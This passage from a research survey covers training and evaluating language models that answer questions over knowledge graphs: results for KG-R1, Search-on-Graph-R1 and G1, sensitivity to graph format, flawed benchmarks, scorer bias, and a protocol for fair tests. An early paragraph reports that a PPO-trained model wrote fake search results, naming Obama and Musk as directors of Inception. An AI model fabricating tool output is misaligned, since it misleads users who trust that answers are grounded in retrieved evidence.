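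Removing the rewards for individual turns lowered Hit@1 from 82.8% to 69.3% on WebQSP and from 65.3% to 52.0% on ComplexWebQuestions. A version trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, scored only 59.6% and 35.7%, but it also had no turn rewards. The PPO version sometimes wrote its own search results instead of retrieving them. When asked who directed *Inception*, it invented a list that included Barack Obama and Elon Musk along with Christopher Nolan.

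Even the normal version didn't always get its answers from the graph. Its search results contained an accepted answer for only 77.5% of WebQSP questions and 52.1% of ComplexWebQuestions questions, both well below its Hit@1. It was therefore marked correct on at least 13% of ComplexWebQuestions questions even though no search had returned an accepted answer. The model may have known or guessed some of these answers.

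### Starting from demonstrations

Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, gave their model worked examples before any trial and error. To make these, they used the SPARQL queries that come with the training questions and describe the route to each answer. They showed each query to a much larger model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, which followed the route by searching a live copy of Freebase. For a question about the capital of the state that exports apple trees, the route runs from apple tree to Washington to Olympia. They kept an example only if every search worked and the final answer matched exactly, which left 99.6% of the examples for WebQSP and 96.0% for ComplexWebQuestions.

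They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the demonstrations with LoRA. The smaller model never received the SPARQL queries, so it had to learn to find the route from the question alone. As in *Search-R1*, they computed the training loss only on the text the model wrote, not on the search results.

Search results come back as a Markdown table. With shortened, made-up identifiers, one for Marie Curie would look like this:

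```
| property                     | propertyLabel  | value | valueLabel |
|------------------------------|----------------|-------|------------|
| people.person.place_of_birth | Place of birth | m.01  | Warsaw     |
| people.person.nationality    | Nationality    | m.02  | Poland     |
```

Sun and colleagues let the model search from several entities at once because it otherwise tended to start from only some of the relevant ones and miss answers reachable from the others.

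In the final stage, GRPO, the reward is:

r = g × e × max(0.3, 1 − 0.05 × max(0, n − T))

Here g is 1 if the model searched at least once and formatted its answer properly, e is 1 if the answer set is exactly right, n is the number of searches, and T is a threshold taken from the demonstrations. If T is 4, a correct answer after six searches receives a reward of 0.9. A wrong answer receives 0 regardless of the number of searches, so the reward favours fewer searches only among correct attempts. After this stage, the average number of searches behind a correct answer fell from 2.68 to 2.28 on WebQSP and from 4.98 to 4.80 on ComplexWebQuestions.

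However, requiring one search doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the graph, because a model could search once, ignore the result and answer from memory.

### What each stage of training adds

The table gives Hit@1 on the two main datasets, using the scores in Sun and colleagues' paper for every system except KG-R1:

| System | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs, Llama-2 7B | 85.7 | 62.6 |
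| KG-R1, Qwen2.5 3B | 82.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no graph | 62.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with search, untrained | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with search, reinforcement only | 80.9 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with search, demonstrations only | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 (both stages) | 91.7 | 88.7 |

The untrained model did worse with the search tool than without it, so access to the graph helped only after training. Most of the improvement came from demonstrations, especially on ComplexWebQuestions, where reinforcement learning alone scored 23 points lower than demonstrations alone. Reinforcement learning can only reward paths through the graph that the model finds, and a weak model seldom finds long ones.

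Reinforcement learning helps more when demonstrations are scarce. It raised exact match from 79.1% to 86.9% with 2,700 ComplexWebQuestions items, but only from 86.3% to 88.7% with 8,700. It also raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, from 82.9% to 89.4%, slightly above the larger Llama. Its effect on WebQSP is less certain, because a second table in the same paper lists 90.9% for demonstrations alone, which would reduce the gain from 2.1 points to 0.8.

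KG-R1's scores are not directly comparable with the others. In its paper, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 24.7% on WebQSP without a graph, while the much smaller Llama in the table scored 62.2%. Differences in scoring or prompting probably explain most of that gap. KG-R1 also searched a small graph for each question. Its developers had built each graph outwards from both the question's entities and the correct answers. Search-on-Graph-R1 searched all of Freebase, though it received the correct starting entities.

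### Moving to another graph

KG-R1's developers tested it on four more sets of questions without retraining. SimpleQuestions and GrailQA use Freebase, as the training data did, while T-REx and QALD-10 use Wikidata. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph are systems that prompt an untrained model to explore the graph. The last column is the plain average of the four scores:

| System | SimpleQuestions | GrailQA | T-REx | QALD-10 | Average |
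|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3 | 8.1 | 22.8 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Reasoning on Graphs, Qwen2.5 7B | 13.0 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 29.3 | 20.6 |
| Think-on-Graph, Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 51.0 | 54.2 |
| Plan-on-Graph, Qwen3 235B | 67.9 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 52.6 | 69.3 |
| KG-R1 3B, trained on WebQSP | 69.2 | 68.6 | 83.4 | 42.0 | 65.8 |
| KG-R1 3B, trained on ComplexWebQuestions | 57.3 | 64.8 | 80.1 | 34.7 | 59.2 |

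Reasoning on Graphs transferred badly, even to new questions over Freebase. Its path-writing model has to generate relation names from what it learned in training. KG-R1 only has to choose from a list of available relations at each step, which probably explains much of its advantage.

The published average for the WebQSP-trained version of KG-R1 is 77.5%, ahead of Plan-on-Graph's 76.0%. But that average counts every question equally, and 5,000 of the 7,333 questions come from T-REx. When each dataset is weighted equally, Plan-on-Graph with the 235-billion-parameter model scores higher. On QALD-10, KG-R1 also trails Think-on-Graph with a 7-billion-parameter model by 9 points. The table doesn't include an untrained Qwen2.5 3B with KG-R1's search tool, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer came from training rather than the tool.

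In one of the published T-REx episodes, the search results accidentally differ in format from KG-R1's training data. They list relations as Wikidata codes such as P282, whereas KG-R1 was trained on readable Freebase names. The model interpreted P282, which means "writing system", as a field for names. KG-R1 scored twice as high on T-REx as on QALD-10, even though the published QALD-10 episode uses readable names. But T-REx questions are much simpler, so we can't use the two scores to measure how much the codes reduced performance.

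### The same graph in a new form

Herbst and colleagues tested whether training makes a model less sensitive to form, using 49 kinds of graph problem and 100 graphs for each, in more than 1.5 million runs. They compared three families of models:

- Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters
- G1, which Guo and colleagues made from the same two Qwen models by fine-tuning and then GRPO on a collection of graph problems called Erdős
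- gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters and no special training on graphs

Training raised average accuracy in the original Erdős notation from 24.3% to 62.5% for the smaller Qwen model and from 34.0% to 69.1% for the larger one. Herbst and colleagues then varied the names, structure and syntax separately.

Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes of each graph in ten random ways and re-sorted the links to match. On problems with a numerical answer, G1's ten answers varied less than Qwen's. They attribute this mainly to better accuracy, since a model that is right every time also gives the same answer every time. The answers became more consistent without becoming much more accurate only on the hardest problems. Renumbering also lowered G1's accuracy more than Qwen's, which suggests that G1 had learned patterns tied to the original node numbers.

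The clearest example is bipartite matching, where the nodes form two groups, such as workers and jobs, and each link means that a worker can do a job. The problem is to pair as many workers with jobs as possible, using each worker and each job at most once. In the Erdős graphs, one group always has the lowest numbers, such as 1 to 4 for workers and 5 to 9 for jobs, so a model can tell the groups apart without examining the links. G1's accuracy dropped after the nodes were randomly renumbered, which breaks this shortcut because worker 2 might become node 7.

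The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter models on four problems. The grouped lists are adjacency lists, which keep each node's neighbours together.

| Problem and model | Sorted list of links | Shuffled list of links | Sorted grouped list | Shuffled grouped list | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, Qwen | 30 | 31 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Shortest path, G1 | 74 | 49 | 72 | 70 | 22 |
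| Number of separate parts, Qwen | 41 | 32 | 42 | 47 | 22 |
| Number of separate parts, G1 | 87 | 61 | 84 | 66 | 43 |
| Share of possible links present, Qwen | 33 | 36 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Share of possible links present, G1 | 99 | 91 | 22 | 13 | 18 |
| Bipartite matching, Qwen | 14 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Bipartite matching, G1 | 85 | 8 | 70 | 8 | 10 |

G1 beat Qwen in every form, so training on one notation didn't make the model worse at these problems in other notations. But the benefit was much smaller in some forms. For shortest paths, training added 44 points with a sorted list, 18 with a shuffled list and 9 with a matrix.

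G1 lost nearly all its skill at bipartite matching when the list of links was shuffled, even though the nodes kept their original numbers, so it must have relied on the order of the list as well. Shuffling also lowered the accuracy of the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, but only from 94% to 70%.

At least one of G1's weaknesses was there before its training. When Herbst and colleagues listed every link in both directions, G1's accuracy at counting links fell from 97% to 17%, even though the prompt explained the repetition. It may have counted each link twice. Untrained Qwen also fell, from 60% to 18%, so training had failed to remove the weakness. The large gpt-oss dropped only from 90% to 84%.

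Herbst and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy varied across four graph notations (Erdős, JSON, NetworkX and PyG). The standard deviation for each problem, averaged over all problems, was 10.5 points for the larger G1, 5.9 for the Qwen model it came from and 3.5 for the larger gpt-oss. On the problem of ordering nodes so that every link points forwards, G1 scored 79% in Erdős and NetworkX, 73% in JSON and 51% in PyG.

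Most of G1's extra variation came from PyG, which changes more than syntax. An ordinary list of three links might be (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3). PyG puts all the starting nodes in one row and all the end nodes in another:

```
[[1, 1, 2], [2, 3, 3]]
```

To find the neighbours of node 1, a model has to find every 1 in the first row and look up the same positions in the second. For undirected graphs, PyG also repeats each link in reverse, which this short example leaves out. Part of the apparent sensitivity to syntax is therefore sensitivity to how the format arranges the links. JSON and NetworkX keep the two ends of each link together, so they are a better test of whether G1 can handle unfamiliar punctuation.

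G1's skill didn't transfer reliably to new kinds of problem either. Herbst and colleagues added 12 that depend on the eigenvalues of a graph's matrix, numbers that describe properties such as how well connected the graph is. The larger G1 model beat Qwen on only seven of them.

Size may not be the only reason the gpt-oss models were more robust, since their general training also differed. They are also slower. The larger gpt-oss model took 7 seconds per question on two graphics processors, while the larger G1 took about 1 second on one.

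### Does the same happen with factual questions?

The G1 results give reason for caution about question answering, but they may not apply directly, because the names in a knowledge graph are meaningful and most questions need only a few links.

KG-R1 and Search-on-Graph-R1 could still have learned to depend on their notation. Search-on-Graph-R1, for example, always receives a table with each entity's name in the last column, and might do worse if the columns were reordered. Its training and testing used the same table layout, so its scores don't measure the effect of changing it.

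KG-R1's developers did try a second format for lists of relations. Freebase names have several parts, and the alternative groups the names that begin the same way:

```
people
  person: nationality, place_of_birth
```

The grouped format cut one example from 156 tokens to 79, but Hit@1 fell from 82.8% to 76.9% on WebQSP and from 65.3% to 61.3% on ComplexWebQuestions. The lower scores come from a new model trained on the grouped format, so they suggest that this format is harder to learn from. They don't show how well a model trained on the flat list would perform with the grouped format.

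### Training on several formats

An obvious remedy is to vary the format during training, so that no single layout predicts the answer. Yang and colleagues did something similar with text passages, but their test used the same kinds of change as the training, so it can't show whether the model would also handle a format not used in training.

To create varied examples of graph evidence, a developer could take the demonstrations that Sun and colleagues collected and use a program to rewrite each table of search results as plain triples, sentences or JSON. The larger model wouldn't have to repeat its searches, because the facts and the correct next step would stay the same.

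A fair test would train one model on Markdown tables alone and another on an equal number of demonstrations in mixed formats. Both would then answer the same questions with search results in Markdown and in a format neither had seen, such as grouped YAML. If the mixed training helped only with the unseen format, it would have made the model more flexible. If it raised both scores equally, it would probably have made the model better at searching in general. The test should also reorder the columns and replace relation names with codes, because the G1 results suggest that changing only the punctuation would be too easy.

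## Can the question-answering benchmarks be trusted to show these effects?

Benchmarks can show large effects, such as the collapse in accuracy when a subgraph lacks the answer path. They are much less reliable for differences of a few points, and most reported effects of format and training are about that size. Wrong gold answers, memorised facts, mismatched instructions and scoring rules can all change a score by that much or more, and they don't always affect the two sides of a comparison equally.

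### Wrong and outdated answers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets by hand. Two annotators reviewed each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, they judged only 57% of the items correct. These are some of the rates:

| Dataset | Questions checked | Judged correct (%) |
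|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49 |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20 |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30 |
| LC-QuAD, both versions | 60 | 38 |
| QALD-9 | 60 | 62 |
| KQAPro | 60 | 67 |
| FreeBaseQA | 60 | 99 |

The margin of error is about 10 points either way for WebQSP, 6 for ComplexWebQuestions and up to 13 for the others. The rates seem to include unclear questions as well as wrong answers.

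Some gold answers were wrong from the start. For "When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?", WebQSP gives 1984, the year he first joined, instead of 1995. Others are out of date. One lists Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, but he left office in 2016. Some questions have no definite answer, such as "What does George Wilson do for a living?", because the name could refer to several people, real and fictional. For a question about "the book" by Charles Darwin, the gold list has 153 entries, 59 of them duplicates.

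Not all of these faults spoil an experiment on format. If the retrieved triples also name Humala as president, a model that reads them is marked right and one that relies on newer knowledge is marked wrong, so the question still tests reading quite well. The low rate for MetaQA may therefore be misleading, since the annotators faulted one of its answers partly for omitting a film from 2023, years after the dataset appeared.

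A gold answer that contradicts the evidence does more damage. If no system can get a share w of the questions right, a true difference of d shrinks to (1 − w)d. If this were true of every faulty question in WebQSP (w = 0.48), a real gain of six points would look like three. The actual shrinkage must be smaller, because Search-on-Graph-R1 scored 91.7% on WebQSP. If the audited sample is typical, that system matched the gold answer on at least about five out of six faulty questions. Many of those gold answers probably agree with Freebase, or are long lists from which a system needs to give only one name. A model trained on WebQSP can also learn its mistakes.

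Zhang and colleagues also built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions over Wikidata. A language model expands a small subgraph until it supports a question of at least two hops, then writes the question, its answers and a SPARQL query. The software keeps the question only if the query returns the same answers. The researchers checked 300 questions and found 289 correct. Anyone can rerun the queries when Wikidata changes, which should keep the answers up to date.

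### Answers the model already knows

Even a benchmark with correct gold answers can be a poor test of evidence formats and training methods if models can answer its questions without evidence. FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions, did best in the audit, but GPT-4o reached 90.4% exact match on it with no evidence, so any format or training method could add at most 9.6 points.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, show that a model's memory can completely hide the value of evidence. They put 24 textbook facts about diseases and drugs into one graph with 80 invented facts, and wrote multiple-choice questions about both. Four models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, scored 100% on the textbook facts with or without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored 100% with the graph and between 22.5% and 32.5% without it, close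 to the 25% expected from guessing. The graph would have looked useless if the models had been tested only on textbook facts. Neither set of questions could be used to compare formats, however, because every model scored 100% with the graph.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tried real exam questions from MedQA, where graph evidence changed scores by at most 3.4 points. They work for the company behind the graph database in the experiment, and they conclude that the models had already learned the facts. That is plausible, but the graph may also have lacked information needed to answer some of the questions.

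Using recent facts doesn't always solve the problem. The same researchers asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, and models given no evidence answered correctly about 84% of the time. Drug names often contain clues to what the drugs are for. For example, the ending "-penem" marks a family of antibiotics.

Another approach is to keep the facts and change the names. Replacing country names with invented ones in KG-LLM-Bench changed the average score by only 0.2 points, but memory could still affect results in other benchmarks. Markowitz and colleagues point out that each question concerned a sample of 200 triples, so knowing how many countries France really borders doesn't help if the sample includes only some of them. In WebQSP, by contrast, the remembered answer is often the gold answer.

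Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, found a larger effect with ordinary text. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote ten versions of each with invented names, dates and numbers. They used rules to keep each version coherent, so that, for example, the dead and injured in an accident still added up to the total. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the changed details, all nine models did worse with the invented versions than with the originals. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss lost 7.0 points and one version of OLMo-3 lost 8.1. Even when the text stated the answer outright, these two models lost 7.0 and 9.3 points.

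However, models that failed on an invented version rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar names seem to help a model work with a text even when it isn't recalling the answer. A drop after renaming therefore doesn't measure how many answers came from memory, and an experimenter should use the same names in every format.

### Missing evidence and the number of hops

In Canedo's corpus, the subgraph contains all the gold answers for 76 of the 82 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, but for only 16 of the 43 from QALD-10. Every question of one or two hops comes from LC-QuAD, and every question of three or more hops comes from QALD. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the average number of gold answers per question, which is 7.7 for QALD and 3.1 for LC-QuAD.

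The table compares these differences. The gain is the increase in F1 from adding the subgraph, with the same strict instruction in both conditions. The middle column omits questions whose answer is a count, since no triple would state the count.

| Hops | Dataset | Subgraphs with every gold answer | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LC-QuAD 2.0 | 46 of 46 | +0.809 |
| 2 | LC-QuAD 2.0 | 30 of 36 | +0.521 |
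| 3 | QALD-10 | 11 of 23 | +0.268 |
| 4 | QALD-10 | 4 of 11 | +0.147 |

Models often had no complete path to follow, so these results are weak evidence that they struggle to follow long paths. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the software had matched the name to the wrong person, and the subgraph was about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond.

Hop counts can also mislead, because Canedo counted the relations in each SPARQL query, which is not always the number of reasoning steps. Only 11 of the 43 QALD questions form a simple chain. In another ten, three or more conditions apply to a single thing, such as a person's job, birthplace and employer.

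Missing answers can also make real differences between systems look smaller. Gao and colleagues compared their system with GCR, which restricts a model's output to paths that exist in the graph. On ComplexWebQuestions, their system's F1 was 5.7 points higher (62.8% against 57.1%). When they dropped the questions whose answers were missing from the graph, the gap grew to 8.3 points (71.4% against 63.1%).

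Finding the answer's name in a subgraph isn't enough to show that the question can be answered from it. Canedo identified 11 three-hop questions whose subgraphs contained the answer's name, but in three of them the answer was not reachable from the entity in the question. A model could answer those three correctly only by guessing or from memory.

### Different instructions for the two conditions

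Canedo's first analysis suggested that graph evidence makes answers worse on difficult questions. F1 was 0.082 lower with the subgraph than without it at three hops, and 0.338 lower at four. Canedo took this as a sign that graphs written as text interfere with multi-hop reasoning, but later retracted the result. The four-hop scores show what went wrong:

| Evidence | Instruction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
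| Subgraph | Use only the supplied facts | 0.208 |
| None | Answer to the best of your knowledge | 0.545 |
| None | Use only the supplied facts | 0.061 |
| Subgraph | Use the facts and your own knowledge | 0.425 |

The original comparison was between the top two rows. The strict instruction made the model with the subgraph ignore its own knowledge, while the model without the subgraph was free to use its own. When both conditions use the strict instruction, the subgraph's effect changes from a loss of 0.338 to a gain of 0.147.

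The mistake is easy to make because an instruction to use the supplied facts seems pointless once those facts are removed. It shows up mainly where models already know a lot. With the plain instruction and no graph, the models scored 0.427 on QALD questions and 0.231 on LC-QuAD, so the unfair advantage was greatest on the questions with the most hops.

The corrected result doesn't prove that the graph helps at four hops either. It covers only 12 questions, seven of which showed no gain. Without the two largest gains, the average falls to 0.028. The strict instruction also nearly prevents a model without facts from answering, so almost any useful evidence will look valuable by comparison.

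A developer usually wants to know whether the graph improves on what the model can already do. The closest comparison, between 0.425 and 0.545, would mean that the graph did harm, but the two figures come from different instructions, and only four of the 12 subgraphs contained the full answer. To settle the question, the model would have to be given the same permissive instruction with and without the graph, which Canedo has not done.

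### A scorer that misreads some replies

An instruction can also change the form of a reply. Canedo's strict template required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the permissive one left the form open, so models often replied in ordinary prose. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and, if it found none, tried to read the answer from the free text. This fallback recovered 76 replies, none of them from the strict template.

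Turning the fallback off reverses the measured effect of the strict instruction when the model has the right subgraph. With the fallback on, the strict template scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one (p = 0.005). With it off, the strict template scored 0.039 higher (p = 0.041). The replies were the same in both cases, and both differences are significant by the usual test. That test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for bias in the scorer, so adding more questions would make the figure more precise without removing the bias.

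The +0.045 figure is probably closer to the truth. The fallback raised the average F1 of 750 permissive replies by 0.085. That is a total gain of about 64 points from at most 76 replies, so the rescued replies must have averaged at least 0.84, and most were probably correct. However, Canedo had not validated the program on either style of reply, and so treats the loss from the instruction as unmeasured.

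Other scorers have similar faults. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that their scorer counted judgements it couldn't read as failures, which lowered scores until they fixed it. Such faults are especially likely to distort comparisons of tuned and untuned models, because tuned models tend to reply with a short name and untuned ones with a sentence.

### Why different scores give different rankings

Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because its wording differs from the reference answer. In WebQSP, the reference answer for the Australian dollar is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge every reply on KGQAGen-10k that failed exact match. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy without evidence from 45.3% to 54.2%, but its accuracy with the necessary triples in the prompt rose only from 82.5% to 84.9%.

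Evidence raised scores by 37 points under exact match but by 31 under the more lenient score. The gain was probably larger under exact match because the triples show the model the expected spelling. In the same way, a format with full names could score higher than one with abbreviated names, even if the model understood both equally well.

Questions with several answers cause further disagreement. About half of the questions in WebQSP have more than one, as do 29% in ComplexWebQuestions. Suppose that a question has four correct answers, and compare three replies. Hit is more lenient than Hit@1, because any correct answer in the reply counts:

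| Reply | Hit | Hit@1 | F1 over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct name | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A wrong name, then three correct ones | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ten names, with all four correct ones first | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

The reply with the best F1 is the only one that fails Hit@1. All three would score zero if the metric required an exact match on the whole set. If grouped JSON helped a model find every answer instead of just one, the improvement could show up in F1 but would not show up in Hit@1.

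Real systems change places for the same reason. Gao and colleagues report these scores on WebQSP, all with GPT-4o writing the answers. In Debate on Graph, several copies of a model with different roles discuss the evidence:

| System | F1 | Hit | Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 50.9 | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| Debate on Graph | 56.1 | 91.2 | 66.9 |
| Reward on Path | 81.9 | 91.0 | 86.0 |

Debate on Graph scores higher than Think-on-Graph on F1 and Hit but lower on Hit@1. Its Hit score matches that of Reward on Path, but its F1 is 26 points lower, probably because it returns many wrong names along with the right ones.

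Papers also name the scores inconsistently. Wu and colleagues, in their rewriting experiments, used the name Hit@1 for the score that Gao and colleagues call Hit. Reasoning on Graphs has a Hit@1 of 85.7% on WebQSP in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, but 78.3% in the one by Gao and colleagues. Different definitions can't fully explain this gap, because even its Hit score in the second comparison is only 81.9%. Taking a competitor's score from another paper is therefore risky.

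### How to run a fair test

Asking the same questions in every condition makes a test both fairer and more sensitive. Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for using different questions with real and invented documents, since a difference in difficulty could explain its entire result. Pairing also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose that 500 questions score 60% in one format and 64% in another, with 10% of answers changing from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. With paired questions, the margin of error on the difference is:

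1.96 × √((0.10 + 0.06 − 0.04²) / 500) ≈ 0.035

The four-point gain is then just large enough to distinguish from chance. If each format were tested on a separate set of 500 questions, the margin of error would be about 6 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

Very small pilots are of little use, even with pairing. In an eight-question pilot by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, graph evidence appeared to help weak models by 25 points and hurt strong ones by 12.5, which are differences of two questions and one question. Both effects disappeared with 200 questions.

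A fair test of a verbalisation or tuning method could go as follows:

1. Choose questions with correct gold answers and a complete answer path in the subgraph. To study depth, take questions of every depth from each dataset. Include some with invented names, and check how many the model can answer without evidence.
2. Write the same triples in every format, in the same order where the format allows it, with readable names for entities and relations. Test codes separately, in both a simple and a complicated notation.
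3. Use the same instruction and ask for the same form of reply in every condition. In a condition without evidence, remove only the facts.
4. Ask every question in every condition and compare the answers question by question. Repeat some runs unchanged to see how many answers flip by chance.
5. Mark about 100 replies from each condition by hand, without knowing which condition they came from, and check that the scorer is equally accurate on short answers and full sentences.
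6. Choose the main score before looking at the results. If questions have several answers, report precision and recall as well as F1.
7. For a tuning method, train several times and test on several formats, including at least one that was absent from training. Add a control with the same amount of training but no access to the evidence, such as the learned constant that matched G-Retriever's graph encoder.
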